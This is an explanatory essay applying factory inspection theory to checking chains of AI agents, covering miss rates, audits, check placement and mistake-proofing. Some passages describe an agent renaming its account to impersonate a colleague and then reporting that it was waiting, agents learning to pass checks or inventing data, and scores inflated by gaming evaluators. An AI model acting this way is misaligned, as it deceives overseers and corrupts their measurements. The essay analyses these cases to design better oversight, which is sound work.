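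*Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* cites research in which people found 50 to 80 percent of defective machined products, even when they inspected every one. Inspectors need considerable training, good lighting and a planned way of scanning the part to reach 80 percent, and many companies don't make the effort. If inspectors missed half of the defects instead of a fifth, one check per stage would bring 72 percent of units through the 12-stage line correctly, instead of 88 percent.

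False alarms can be a larger problem than missed defects. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) reports an experiment in which 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons programme examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85 percent of the defective parts, slightly more than the industry average of 80 percent, but also 35 percent of the acceptable ones. According to the paper, such a high scrap rate is unusual in visual inspection.

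On the 12-stage line, inspectors with these rates would produce 87 percent correct units, almost the same as the inspectors in the running example. But they would reject 37.5 percent of all attempts, and 89 percent of the rejected work would be good. Each stage would take 1.6 attempts on average, raising the cost of a finished unit from 19.7 to 28.8. Managers who measured only how many defects inspectors caught would still rate these inspectors above those in the running example.

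The experiment also tested whether inspectors know when they need help. Under See's 2014 plan, each inspector rated their confidence in every decision, and a second inspector re-examined the parts with low or medium ratings. The final results showed that this phased approach was neither effective nor efficient, although See's early impression was that a second review might improve accuracy. One possible reason is that inspectors were confident about many of their mistakes, so those parts never reached the second inspector. Using a verifier only when AI agents' votes are close fails in the same way when the agents unanimously choose a wrong answer.

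To catch a defect, an inspector has to search the right spot and then decide that what is there counts as a defect. If the chance of finding the spot is v and the chance of judging it correctly is w, the miss rate is 1 − vw. An inspector who looks at 85 percent of the surface and correctly judges 94 percent of the defects there misses about 20 percent of all defects. According to Drury's contribution to the 2017 panel, a model of this kind predicted both hits and false alarms well, with correlations above 0.8 in 10 of 11 data sets. Drury considers searching the step less likely to reach a high success rate.

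The same breakdown applies to an AI reviewer of files. If it opens only six files out of ten and recognises 80 percent of the errors in those, its miss rate is 52 percent, whatever it reports about the other four. A log of the files it opened would show that it skipped four, which a test of its judgement on single files would not reveal.

See and colleagues say that giving inspectors too little time leads to missed defects and giving them too much leads to false alarms. They recommend at most two hours of continuous inspection. Choosing better inspectors is hard. In seven studies of more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners, individual differences often mattered more than anything the researchers changed, but no test of eyesight, reasoning or visual search, alone or in combination, explained more than 4 percent of the variation in accuracy.

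### Rare defects

Inspectors find a smaller share of defects when defects are rare. In the mammography study *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians missed some cancers when 1 percent of cases had cancer but found the same ones when 50 percent did. False positives were slightly less common at the lower rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Low motivation probably does not explain the misses, because the rare cancers appeared among what seemed to be real patients, while the common ones appeared in an obvious laboratory exercise.

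This behaviour can be reasonable. Suppose an inspector forms an impression of how bad each unit looks and rejects those beyond some threshold. Impressions of good and defective units follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Moving the threshold up produces fewer false alarms and more misses. An inspector who wants to balance the costs of the two errors should reject a unit when:

(probability that it is defective) × (cost of a miss) > (probability that it is good) × (cost of a false alarm)

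As defects become rarer, a unit has to look worse before rejecting it is the better choice. For the inspector in the running example, the two bell curves are about 2.5 standard deviations apart. If the stage's error rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, the best threshold moves up by about 0.66 standard deviations. The miss rate then rises from 0.20 to 0.43, and the false-alarm rate falls from 0.05 to 0.01. The stage makes a fifth as many errors, but the share of accepted work that is wrong falls only from 1.1 percent to 0.44 percent.

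At extremely low defect rates, an inspector who kept the threshold fixed would be no more useful. With one defective unit in a million and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the factory would reject about 50,000 good units for each defective one it made, and would still miss a fifth of the defective units. See and colleagues consider human detection ineffective at this defect rate.

The effect also makes inspectors hard to test. The usual method is to mix units with known defects into the work and count how many the inspector finds. If the test batch contains far more defects than the normal flow, the measured miss rate will probably be too low. But a batch with a realistic defect rate has to be large. Measuring a miss rate of 0.2 to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 250 defective units. If 5 percent of units are naturally defective, someone would have to determine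 the true state of about 4,900 units to find that many. The same arithmetic applies to an AI verifier, so a team that tests its verifier on 20 wrong answers learns very little about the miss rate.

An inspection result also depends on the inspector and the conditions. In *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972), Deming argued that the observer's name or the test date may be very important data, and that omitting them can greatly reduce the value of the result. For an AI verifier, the equivalent record would include the model version and its instructions.

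### Two inspectors, one responsibility

According to Baudin's account of *Out of the Crisis*, Deming also objected that repeated inspection dilutes responsibility. Each inspector may make less effort, assuming that somebody else will catch the defect, so two inspectors might do worse than one.

Psychologists call the loss of effort social loafing, and *Redundant Automation Monitoring* measured it in people who had to watch an automatic system for failures. People who shared the task with a partner and didn't expect feedback on their own performance made fewer cross-checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people who worked alone. Even with both partners' findings combined, the team did no better than one person alone. When partners expected individual feedback, each monitored about as well as a person working alone, and the team did better than one person.

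A calculation shows why the loss was enough to cancel the benefit. Suppose a person working alone finds 80 percent of failures, and each person in a pair finds 25 percent fewer, or 60 percent. If their misses are independent, together they find 84 percent. The second person adds only 4 percentage points, and a slight tendency to miss the same failures would remove even that. With independent misses, the pair would do worse than one person only if each found fewer than 55 percent.

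The experiment therefore supports the claim that two inspectors may be no better than one, which is weaker than Deming's claim. A factory with two inspectors would still be worse off, because it would pay for both and might get more false alarms. The remedy in the experiment was individual feedback, which a factory can provide by recording each inspector's decisions separately and occasionally giving both inspectors units with known defects.

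It is unclear whether AI agents make less effort when they know that another agent will check their work. A team can test this by running the same verifier on the same cases with and without a mention of a later review. Shared mistakes are a separate problem that can occur even if a verifier makes the same effort every time.

### Warnings that agents ignore

A check improves a chain only if finding an error leads to action. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent AI systems. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on it. A deviation was flagged in 31 percent of runs, but no response removed the mistake from the information the agents were using.

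The sample includes only failed runs, so these figures are not miss rates. A run in which an agent caught and corrected its error may well have succeeded and been left out. The study can therefore show how checking goes wrong in failed runs, but not how often checking works. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one in full. It rated its confidence as high for only about four records in ten.

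Even so, it identifies a source of error that a verifier's miss rate does not measure. Suppose the check in the running example still finds 80 percent of errors, but the agents ignore half of its rejections. The effective miss rate is then 0.6 and the effective false-alarm rate is 0.025, and the share of 12-stage chains that finish correctly falls from 0.88 to 0.68. Making the agents act on the existing verifier's rejections would be cheaper than buying a better verifier.

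Retrying after an inspector flags an error may not be enough, because the retry can repeat the error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' information to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. Errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run, and the median gap before the visible failure was two-thirds of the run's length. Checking only the final answer would therefore often reveal the damage long after the error that caused it.

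A verifier that checks each agent's output will miss a final answer that no agent wrote. In the same study, a scan of 58 runs of one system found 26 in which a content filter had stopped the agent in charge and the surrounding software had then produced such an answer. A rule that rejects any answer without a matching agent message would catch every such case, provided that the log is complete.

### When the worker aims at passing the check

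The analysis so far assumes that the worker's mistakes don't depend on what the inspector looks for. This is true of misprinted labels checked by a camera, but people and AI agents can learn what gets accepted. When they do, the miss rate measured on ordinary mistakes no longer applies.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A check that only searched the chat for a question addressed to Alex would have accepted the step, though nothing here shows that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

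A miss rate is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose workers in the running example make two kinds of error, and the check catches all of the first kind, which makes up 80 percent of errors, and none of the second, so m is 0.2. If the workers learn to make only the second kind, but make errors just as often, the miss rate rises to 1. Only 52 percent of units are then correct after 12 stages, slightly fewer than with no checks, because the check still rejects some good work.

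Meanwhile, the rejection rate falls from 8.75 percent to 4.75 percent, which would look like an improvement to a manager. The rate would also fall if the workers made fewer errors, so the manager can't tell from the rate alone which of the two happened.

Unlimited retries can have a similar effect even when the worker isn't trying to game the check, so limiting them protects quality as well as saving money. Suppose the check has a miss rate of 0.2, independently at each attempt. It will then accept a unit that the worker can't fix after five attempts on average, and the unit will still be defective. With a limit of three attempts, the check accepts 49 percent of these units, compared with 89 percent with a limit of ten, and the factory can send the rest to someone who may be able to fix them.

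The risk grows if the worker learns the reason for each rejection. Knowing the reason helps an honest worker correct a mistake, but it also helps a worker find an answer that only looks right. For example, if an AI agent learns that a check rejects reports with an empty date field, it can look up the date or invent one. The check would accept either unless it also compared the date with the source.

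The same problem affects measurements of what a worker can do. Suppose an agent can solve 50 tasks out of 100, and an evaluator counts every accepted answer as a success. With a miss rate of 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the agent's expected score is 57.5 percent. If the agent finds a way to get all its failures accepted, the score rises to 97.5 percent, although it still solves only half the tasks. If the evaluator detects the cheating and counts those answers as failures, the score is 47.5 percent. The choice of what counts as success can therefore change the measured ability more than a real improvement would.

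One protection is to audit some of the accepted work in a way that the worker can't see or learn from. In 100 accepted results from one stage of the running example, an accurate audit should find about one error if the workers were making ordinary mistakes, and about five if they had learned to make only the errors that the stage's regular check misses. The audit has to stay separate from rewards and retries, because a worker that sees the results and tries again until it passes could end up making errors that the audit misses too.

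## Using inspection to find causes and prevent defects

An audit of accepted work is worth doing even if the factory never rejects the units it examines, because it can reveal that something about the work has changed. Any inspection can serve this purpose as well as sorting good units from bad. If a unit passes a check after stage three and fails one after stage four, the factory can set the unit aside, and it also knows that stage four needs attention. Models of inspection placement and rework treat defect rates as fixed, so they count only the benefit of sorting units.

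Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer at Toyota, distinguished between judgment inspection and informative inspection. Grout and Downs explain in *A Brief Tutorial* that judgment inspection sorts good units from bad ones, while informative inspection uses the results to correct the process. *Informative Inspection and Daily Work* (2017) adds that sorting helps little in a service, because the customer has already received the defective service and the company can only try to make up for it.

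The information is most valuable when a fault persists. Suppose each stage of the 12-stage line holds one unit, and stage one breaks and spoils every unit until someone repairs it. If the only check is at the end, the factory will have made 12 bad units and spent 78 on processing them by the time the first one gets there and reveals the fault. With a check right after stage one, it learns of the fault after making one bad unit and spending 1. If ten units are also waiting between each pair of stages, the final check reveals the fault only after 122 bad units. Grout and Downs likewise say that stocks of unfinished work have to be low for feedback to be fast.

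### Improving a stage or checking it

The third of Deming's 14 points for managers, in the Deming Institute's list, begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality." Deming wanted companies to build quality into the product so that they would no longer need mass inspection. According to Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection*, he was attacking the practice of relying on sorting, rework and scrap instead. This advice is compatible with his all-or-none rule because the rule covers what to do while a fraction p of units is defective, and the third point is about reducing p.

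The 12-stage line shows how much an improvement is worth. In each case below, the factory scraps rejected units and has a perfect final check:

| Change to the line | Good units per 100 started | Cost per good unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 23.1 |
| Add a check after stage 6 | 54 | 20.9 |
| Add checks after stages 4 and 8 | 54 | 20.6 |
| Raise one stage's yield to 0.99 | 56 | 22.2 |
| Make one stage perfect | 57 | 22.0 |
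| Raise every stage's yield to 0.96 | 61 | 20.4 |
| Raise every stage's yield to 0.975 | 74 | 16.9 |

Raising every stage's yield by one percentage point saves more than the best pair of added checks. But making one stage perfect saves only half as much as adding a check after stage six, because that check finds defects from six stages. Deming's advice therefore works best when applied to improvements that affect many stages, such as better material or training.

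The table leaves out the cost of the improvement. The factory may have to pay that only once, but it pays for a check on every unit. Raising one stage's yield to 0.99 saves 0.9 per good unit, so over 10,000 good units it would justify spending about 9,000. Improvement also reduces the need for checks. Once every stage's yield is above about 0.987, no check before the final one saves more than it costs.

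Preventing defects saves less when mistakes can be rolled back than when the unit must be scrapped. With perfect checks at the best interval for each case, halving the error rate at every stage lowers the cost of a finished unit from 16.3 to 14.9 with rollback, and from 20.6 to 16.4 with scrap. This is one reason a software team may reasonably rely more on checks and retries than a factory does. If the checks are fallible, however, preventing errors also reduces the number that escape. With the earlier inspector, who misses a fifth of defects, halving the error rate raises the share of correct units after 12 stages from 0.88 to 0.94.

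### Control charts and stopping the line

*Deming's 14 Points*, a university summary, recommends in its version of the third point that statistical control of the process replace mass inspection. The usual tool is the control chart, on which the factory plots the results of regular samples in time order. Chance variation rarely crosses the chart's limits, so a result outside them suggests a special cause, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of material, and someone should look for it.

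Suppose the factory samples 100 units at a time from a stage with a defect rate of 5 percent. The standard deviation of the sample's defect rate is 2.2 percentage points. The upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, at 11.5 percent, so 12 or more defective units trigger a search. A stable process exceeds this limit about once in 230 samples. If the defect rate jumps to 20 percent, the next sample will almost certainly exceed it. If the rate only doubles to 10 percent, it takes between three and four samples on average to exceed the limit.

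Wide control limits delay the discovery of small changes, but narrower ones would make people look for causes that don't exist. A defect within the limets needs a different response, because it comes from the ordinary working of the process. Deming's tenth point is that most causes of low quality belong to the system and are beyond workers' power to change, so managers have to change the system.

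Shingo objected that control charts rely on sampling, which lets some defects through. He also thought that charts helped factories keep defects at their current level instead of eliminating them, and that in practice feedback and corrective action came too slowly. Grout and Downs accept that checking every unit gives faster feedback than sampling. But they argue that corrective action depends on the attitude of managers and workers, so Shingo's own methods could fail for the same reason.

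Stopping the line is one way to make sure that someone acts. If stage one is spoiling every unit, a stop loses no good output. If it spoils one unit in ten, a stop delays nine good units for every bad one it prevents, so it is worthwhile only if people use the time to find and remove the cause. A reader who discussed the subject with Shingo in 1989 commented on Michel Baudin's blog that in Shingo's system the cost of stops is accepted as an investment in improvement.

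### Mistake-proofing

Detecting the mistake before it produces a defect is better still. Shingo called this source inspection, which means checking, before an operation starts, that the conditions for good work exist.

Grout and Downs quote an example from General Motors. A machine welded nuts to a sheet metal panel so that workers could later bolt parts to it. The nuts were fed in underneath, where the operator couldn't see them. If the feed jammed, the machine went through its cycle without a nut. Sometimes nobody noticed until the car was welded together and a bolt had nothing to screw into.

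The engineers drilled a hole through the electrode that holds the nut and ran an insulated wire through it. When a nut is in place, it touches the wire and completes an electrical circuit. Without a nut, no current flows and the machine stays idle. The machine therefore inspects every panel without extra work from the operator.

Shingo called such devices poka-yoke, Japanese for mistake-proofing. *Zero Quality Control Source Inspection and the Poka-Yoke System* gives 112 examples, most costing less than $100. Shingo wanted to inspect every unit, which is consistent with Deming's rule when inspection costs almost nothing. A $100 device used on 100,000 panels costs a tenth of a cent per panel. If a missing nut costs $10 to put right, the device pays for itself when the feed fails more than once in 10,000 panels.

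Where source inspection was impossible, Shingo preferred that workers check their own output or, if they couldn't, that the next worker check it. One of his devices was for workers who sometimes forgot one of the two springs in a switch. They put two springs in a dish before assembling the switch, and a spring left in the dish afterward showed that the switch was missing one.

Baudin (2014), in *Using Poka-Yoke Techniques for Early Defect Detection*, criticises this device because it adds a step and doesn't physically prevent the mistake. A new or hurried worker will probably skip the step. He prefers devices such as the shaped slots in a printer, where an ink cartridge of the wrong colour won't fit and nobody has any reason to bypass the check.

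Mistake-proofing suits omissions and mix-ups, which a device can detect with a yes-or-no check. According to Grout and Downs, control charts work better for defects that come from variation in a measured quantity, such as weld strength that slowly declines.

### Learning from the final test alone

Sometimes a factory can't check the intermediate stages, for example because a component works only after assembly. The factory then has to infer from the finished products which stage went wrong.

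Detecting a drop in a stage's yield takes more data the further the check is from that stage. Suppose the yield of stage one on the 12-stage line falls from 0.95 to 0.85. If the factory checks right after stage one, about 140 units from before the change and 140 from after it give an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 percent significance level. If it checks only at the end of the line, it needs about 1,200 units from each period. The share of good units there falls only from 54 to 48 percent, because later stages would have spoiled many of the affected units anyway.

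Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, derives a general limit on such inferences. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a stage is working properly. Each quality grade has probability P after that stage if it is working properly and Q if it isn't. Emadi measures the signal as Δ², the sum of (P − Q)²/Q over the grades. Each later stage preserves at most a fraction η of the signal, so after d more stages it is at most η^d × Δ².

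The signal shrinks because later stages make units that started out different look alike. In one of Emadi's examples, 85 percent of good units are still good after polishing and retesting, 14 percent are marginal and 1 percent are defective. Of the defective units, 20 percent come out good, 30 percent marginal and 50 percent defective. The overlap between these two sets of results is the sum of the smaller percentage for each grade, which is 20 + 14 + 1, or 35 percent. No other pair of starting grades overlaps less, so η is at most 0.65. Ten such stages would leave at most 1.3 percent of the signal.

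If the chances of a false alarm and of a miss may add up to at most a, the number of finished units the engineer needs is:

n ≥ (1 − a)²/(η^d × Δ²)

Leaving out the factor (1 − a)², which changes little, gives the greatest distance at which n units can reveal a fault:

critical distance ≈ ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η)

Emadi applies this to a process with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and a signal strength Δ² of 0.2. The numerator is ln 2,000, or 7.6. If η is 0.85, the critical distance is about 47 stages, so the final test can't reveal faults at the very start of the process. If η is 0.90, the distance is about 72 stages, so the test can reveal faults at any stage.

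A fault just outside the critical distance requires only moderately more wafers than are available, but the number grows quickly with distance. At η = 0.85, it doubles about every four stages. With a = 0.1, a fault 50 stages from the test requires at least 13,700 wafers, compared with the 10,000 available, and a fault 100 stages away requires 46 million.

Adding an intermediate check helps far more than testing extra wafers. In Emadi's example, a final test costs $10 and an intermediate measurement costs $50. With one measurement at the midpoint, no stage is more than 25 stages from a check, and the minimum number of wafers needed falls to about 240. By Emadi's budget formula, testing them costs at least $14,000, compared with $137,000 using final tests alone. The factory has to measure only these wafers to diagnose a fault, rather than every wafer it makes, as it would to sort its output.

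No method can find a fault beyond the critical distance, but a nearer one may still be hard to find. The overlap calculation gives only an upper bound on η, so the true critical distance may be shorter than the calculated one. The formula compares two cases that differ at one known stage, but a factory can't tell from a fall in the final pass rate alone which of 50 stages caused it. The factory would need something like two groups of wafers that used different machines at the stage in question.

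Emadi tested the theory mainly on simulated chains with a known η. In a chain with η = 0.7, a simple test did no better than guessing beyond about 23 stages, slightly short of the predicted limit of 26. The simulations confirm the mathematics, but they don't measure η in a real factory.

A team with a chain of AI agents could try to get more data by running the later steps many times from the same starting point. The extra runs add little information if they tend to succeed or fail together. On school maths problems, Emadi found a correlation of about 0.49 between the outcomes of such runs, so 16 runs gave only as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

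### Placing checks for diagnosis

Emadi shows that if all stages lose signal at the same rate, evenly spaced checks are best, because the hardest fault to diagnose is the one furthest from the next check. In a simulation with 20 stages and three intermediate checks, the worst-case error was 0.41 with even spacing and 0.77 with the checks bunched near one end.

If the rates differ, a greedy rule uses the fewest checks. The planner adds up ln(1/η) stage by stage from the start, places a check at the last point where the total is still within the limit of ln(nΔ²) − 2 ln(1 − a), and begins the next segment there. In Emadi's example, a customer has 50 contacts with a company, and the early contacts blur the signal most. With data on 1,000 customers, the rule places only one check, after the sixteenth contact.

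These plans minimise the data needed for diagnosis but don't account for the cost of wasted processing, so they can differ from the cheapest plan for sorting. On the ordinary 12-stage line, both methods put two added checks after stages 4 and 8. If stage 12 costs 10 instead of 1, the cheapest plan adds checks after stages 4, 8 and 11, at a cost of 30.5 per good unit. The best plan for diagnosis with three added checks still puts them after stages 3, 6 and 9, which raises the cost to 31.4.

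The conflict between keeping costs low and finding the causes of defects is sharper when repairs cost the same at any stage. The cheapest plan is then a single check at the end, which is the worst place to learn about early stages. A factory can keep costs low and still learn about those stages by checking every unit at the end and a small sample at points along the line.

### Finding the faulty step in a chain of AI agents

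Software can record everything each agent reads and writes, but it is still hard to find why a chain failed. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. Given the complete record and the correct answer to the task, the best AI method that only read the record named the right agent in 65.9 percent of runs and the right step in 30.3 percent. Naming the agent is easier because the same agent may act many times in a run, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

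When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the system description, leaving only the agents' outputs, step-level accuracy fell to 17 percent. Letting the method rerun parts of the chain to test suspected causes raised it to 33.3 percent. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better. *DCFA* (2026) reports that existing methods get worse as the record of a run grows.

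Finding the cause is hard partly because studies define it differently. *DCFA* looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could have rescued the run. Chen and colleagues blame a later verifier if it was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. If an agent misreads a contract date and the verifier accepts it, the first definition gives engineers a reason to improve the agent, and the second a reason to improve the check. Even the experts, working independently, agreed only moderately on which step caused the failure, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

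### Mistake-proofing for AI agents

Preventing a mistake avoids the need to trace it. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested ordinary programs that check an agent's action before it takes effect, much as the wire in the welding machine detects a missing nut.

The first test used shell commands, which are typed instructions that run programs. Althoubi took 1,986 valid commands from a public collection and altered them to make 7,944 invalid ones. The verifier checks whether a command follows the rules of the language, whether the program exists on the computer, and whether it accepts the options given. The verifier caught 95.8 percent of invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0 percent of valid ones. Each check typically took under three milliseconds.

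The first two checks caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. The third caught most of the rest. It also caused every false alarm, because the verifier extracts a program's options from its help pages and sometimes misses one. Withholding judgement on one ambiguous kind of option reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.0 percent without missing any more errors. But none of the invalid commands in the benchmark had an error in that kind of option, so this change might miss some errors in practice.

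Four in five commands in the benchmark were invalid, probably far more than a working agent would produce. If only 5 percent were invalid, about two-thirds of the full verifier's rejections would be false alarms. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when it fails one of the first two checks, and warning the agent when an option looks wrong. Shingo's devices similarly can either stop a process or warn the operator.

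The second test used 640 edits to Python files. A file may change after an agent reads it and before the agent edits it. If the agent specifies the edit by line number and someone has added a line above, the edit overwrites the wrong lines but appears to succeed. In the test, a shift of one line silently corrupted 99.1 percent of files. Edits specified by function name changed the wrong function 12.7 percent of the time even in unchanged files, because two functions can have the same name.

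An edit instruction can instead quote the text to be replaced. If that text is no longer in the file, the edit fails visibly and the agent can read the file again. Like the printer slot, this format prevents misplaced edits. When edits required an exact match and were refused if the quoted text appeared more than once, no edit went to the wrong place, but only 18 percent of edits to changed files succeeded on the first attempt.

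Accepting approximate matches raised the success rate on changed files to 97.7 percent, but the other 2.3 percent of edits were silently wrong. If failures were independent, 24 percent of chains making 12 such edits would end with at least one corrupted file. When one instruction changed two or more places, the silent failure rate was 39 percent.

Althoubi also built a stricter program that accepts an approximate match only if it is very close and clearly better than the next best candidate. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but applied only 51 percent of single edits to changed files. This is better than accepting any approximate match if a silent error does more than about 21 times as much harm as a refused edit. Silent errors are likely to be that harmful when nobody tests the result, since a rollback can't begin until someone notices the error.

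The experiments don't show how often real agents make these mistakes, because Althoubi introduced the errors deliberately, on one computer. The only actions written by an AI model were 42 commands and 9 edits, all of which were valid. The verifier checks only whether an action can work as written, so it would accept a correctly typed command to delete the wrong folder.

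## Experiments on where to check chains of AI agents

Althoubi's programs check one action at a time. In a chain of several agents, a team also has to decide which outputs to check. In the factory models, checking early avoids work on units that are already bad and reveals faults sooner. Early checks have another benefit in chains of AI agents, because an error can become harder to recognise each time an agent rewrites it.

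### Checks at every handoff or only at the end

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested checks at the handoffs, where one agent passes its output to the next, in a chain that writes financial reports. The first agent extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third turns these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and the fourth reviews the report for consistency. Each agent after the first sees only the previous agent's output, not the filings.

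The researchers used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions with known answers about company filings. After the first agent finished, a program planted 346 hallucinations (false statements by an AI, in this case wrong figures), two or three per question. It changed dollar amounts by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The main experiment used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents and compared three setups: no checks, a check after the last agent, and a check at every handoff. The check was an ordinary program that compared the figures with reference values. At a handoff, it also gave the next agent the correct value.

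| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of false figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that when a team checks matters more than whether it checks, but their design mixes timing with the ability to repair. The end check could flag a false figure, but no agent came after it to correct the report, so the 2.3-point difference between the first two arms is probably chance variation between runs. A factory inspector who couldn't reject anything wouldn't reduce defects either, anywhere on the line. To isolate timing, the experiment would need a fourth arm in which the end check sent the report back for correction.

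The quality ratings also seem to vary by chance. The end check couldn't improve a report, yet reports in that arm scored 0.28 higher than reports with no check. That difference is larger than the 0.23 drop from no check to a check at every handoff. The handoff checks may still have done some damage. In 87 of the 266 cases they caught, the agents removed the false figure without adding the right one, which left a gap. The rater judged only whether the report was consistent, so a fluent report based on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

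A separate experiment in the paper gives better evidence on timing. Singh and Pawar ran the same kind of chain with another model and tried to detect the planted figures in each agent's output, without correcting anything. One detector was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which looked for suspicious claims without any reference values. The other was a program that had the reference values.

| Output examined | Detected by GPT-4o | Detected by the program |
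|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

For both detectors, nearly all of the decline happens in the first two handoffs. Once an agent has turned a false cost into a growth rate, a detector has to undo the calculation to find the mistake. The miss rate is fixed in the placement models, but here the program's rises from 8 to 33 percent along the chain, which favours early checks. Part of the rise may be harmless, because a detector can't find a figure that an agent has left out of the report. In the main experiment, 39 percent of the false figures were missing from the final report even with no checks. The program still detected two-thirds of the errors at the end, so an end check that could trigger corrections might have done much better than 58.4 percent.

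The three handoff checks flagged 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 percent of the false figures. Together they caught 76.9 percent, rather than the 89 percent expected if their misses had been independent, because the later checks mostly flagged figures that the first had already flagged. Singh and Pawar therefore recommend prioritizing the first check over the others.

However, no arm used the first check alone, and the results suggest that it might not have been enough. After the first check, 70 percent of the false figures remained in the second agent's output, compared with 92 percent in the arm with no checks. After the second check, the share fell to 25 percent, compared with 66 percent without checks. The second check found few new errors, but repeating the warning may have made the agents act on it.

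A working team may also lack the reference values. Singh and Pawar asked several AI models to find the false figures in the first agent's output without those values. The weakest model detected 51 percent of the false figures and the strongest 87 percent. The models found wrong percentages more easily than wrong dollar amounts, because a figure for a large company's costs can be far from correct and still look plausible.

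### Where errors enter

Singh and Pawar planted every error after the first agent, so the design of their experiment favours early checks. How well their results apply to ordinary work depends on where errors occur naturally.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) followed natural errors through a chain of three agents. A planner proposes an answer, an executor sees that answer and works on the question, and a critic reviews the result and gives the final answer. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 multiple-choice questions about programming, logic and general exam subjects.

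Barrak traces the vast majority of unrecovered failures to the planner, the first agent in the chain. Planners' error rates ranged from under 1 percent for Gemini on programming to 40 percent for GPT-4o on exam questions. But the rule for assigning blame partly produces this result. If all three agents give a wrong answer, Barrak attributes the failure to the planner, even if the executor and critic would have failed on their own. A question that is too hard for every model therefore counts as a planner error.

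In the same results, GPT-4o as planner was wrong on 28.6 percent of the logic questions, and a chain of three GPT-4o agents had the same error rate, so the two later stages brought no net improvement. On the exam questions, the same chain reduced the error rate from 40.5 to 22.8 percent, so further review by the same model can sometimes help.

Replacing the executor with Claude and the critic with Gemini lowered the error rate on the logic questions to 19.4 percent, still higher than the 15.5 percent for Gemini alone. The weaker models' answers may have misled Gemini, although the difference is only 11 questions out of 283.

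Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, which were longer and also had no planted errors, and found that errors typically arose early. The first error occurred while an agent was carrying out a step in 34 runs, while an agent was planning in 24, and while the team was taking on the task in 13. In ten of these 13, a manager agent had given its team a garbled version of the task or a different one, so the team could not have produced the right answer however carefully it worked.

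People had marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Wang and colleagues placed the first error at the same step in 40 of them, earlier in 37 and later in 11. When they placed it earlier, the plan or list of facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the step people had marked acted on it. A check on plans would come before many of the mistakes people notice. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how many good plans such a check would reject.

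The AI annotator also judged which controls could have observed each error and reached the faulty information:

| Control | Runs in which it could have reached the error | Runs in which it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence | 70 | 11 |
| A statement of the task, fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files or web pages | 41 | 17 |
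| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 36 | 20 |

An independent judge could catch the widest range of errors, but narrower controls often act closer to where the error starts. In 25 runs, for example, the first error occurred because an agent invented a fact, lookup result or tool input. A rule against storing claims without a source would have stopped most of these errors, much as the printer slot stops the wrong cartridge. However, nobody reran the tasks with these controls, so the counts show which controls are worth testing but not how many failures they would prevent.

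### Repair by later agents

A later AI agent may be able to repair an earlier error, but only if it still has the information needed to work out the right answer.

In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied this information directly. They gave 120 maths word problems to a chain of four agents, which in turn extracted the quantities, set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer. Normally, each agent after the first saw only the previous agent's message. They put a wrong step and a wrong answer into the first agent's message, and in some versions of the experiment they also showed later agents the original problem. They tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download, with extended reasoning switched off.

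| Model | Chain, no fault | Chain with fault | Chain with fault, all later agents see the problem | One direct call, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.8% | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 57.5% | 81.7% |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 58.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 36.7% | 51.7% |

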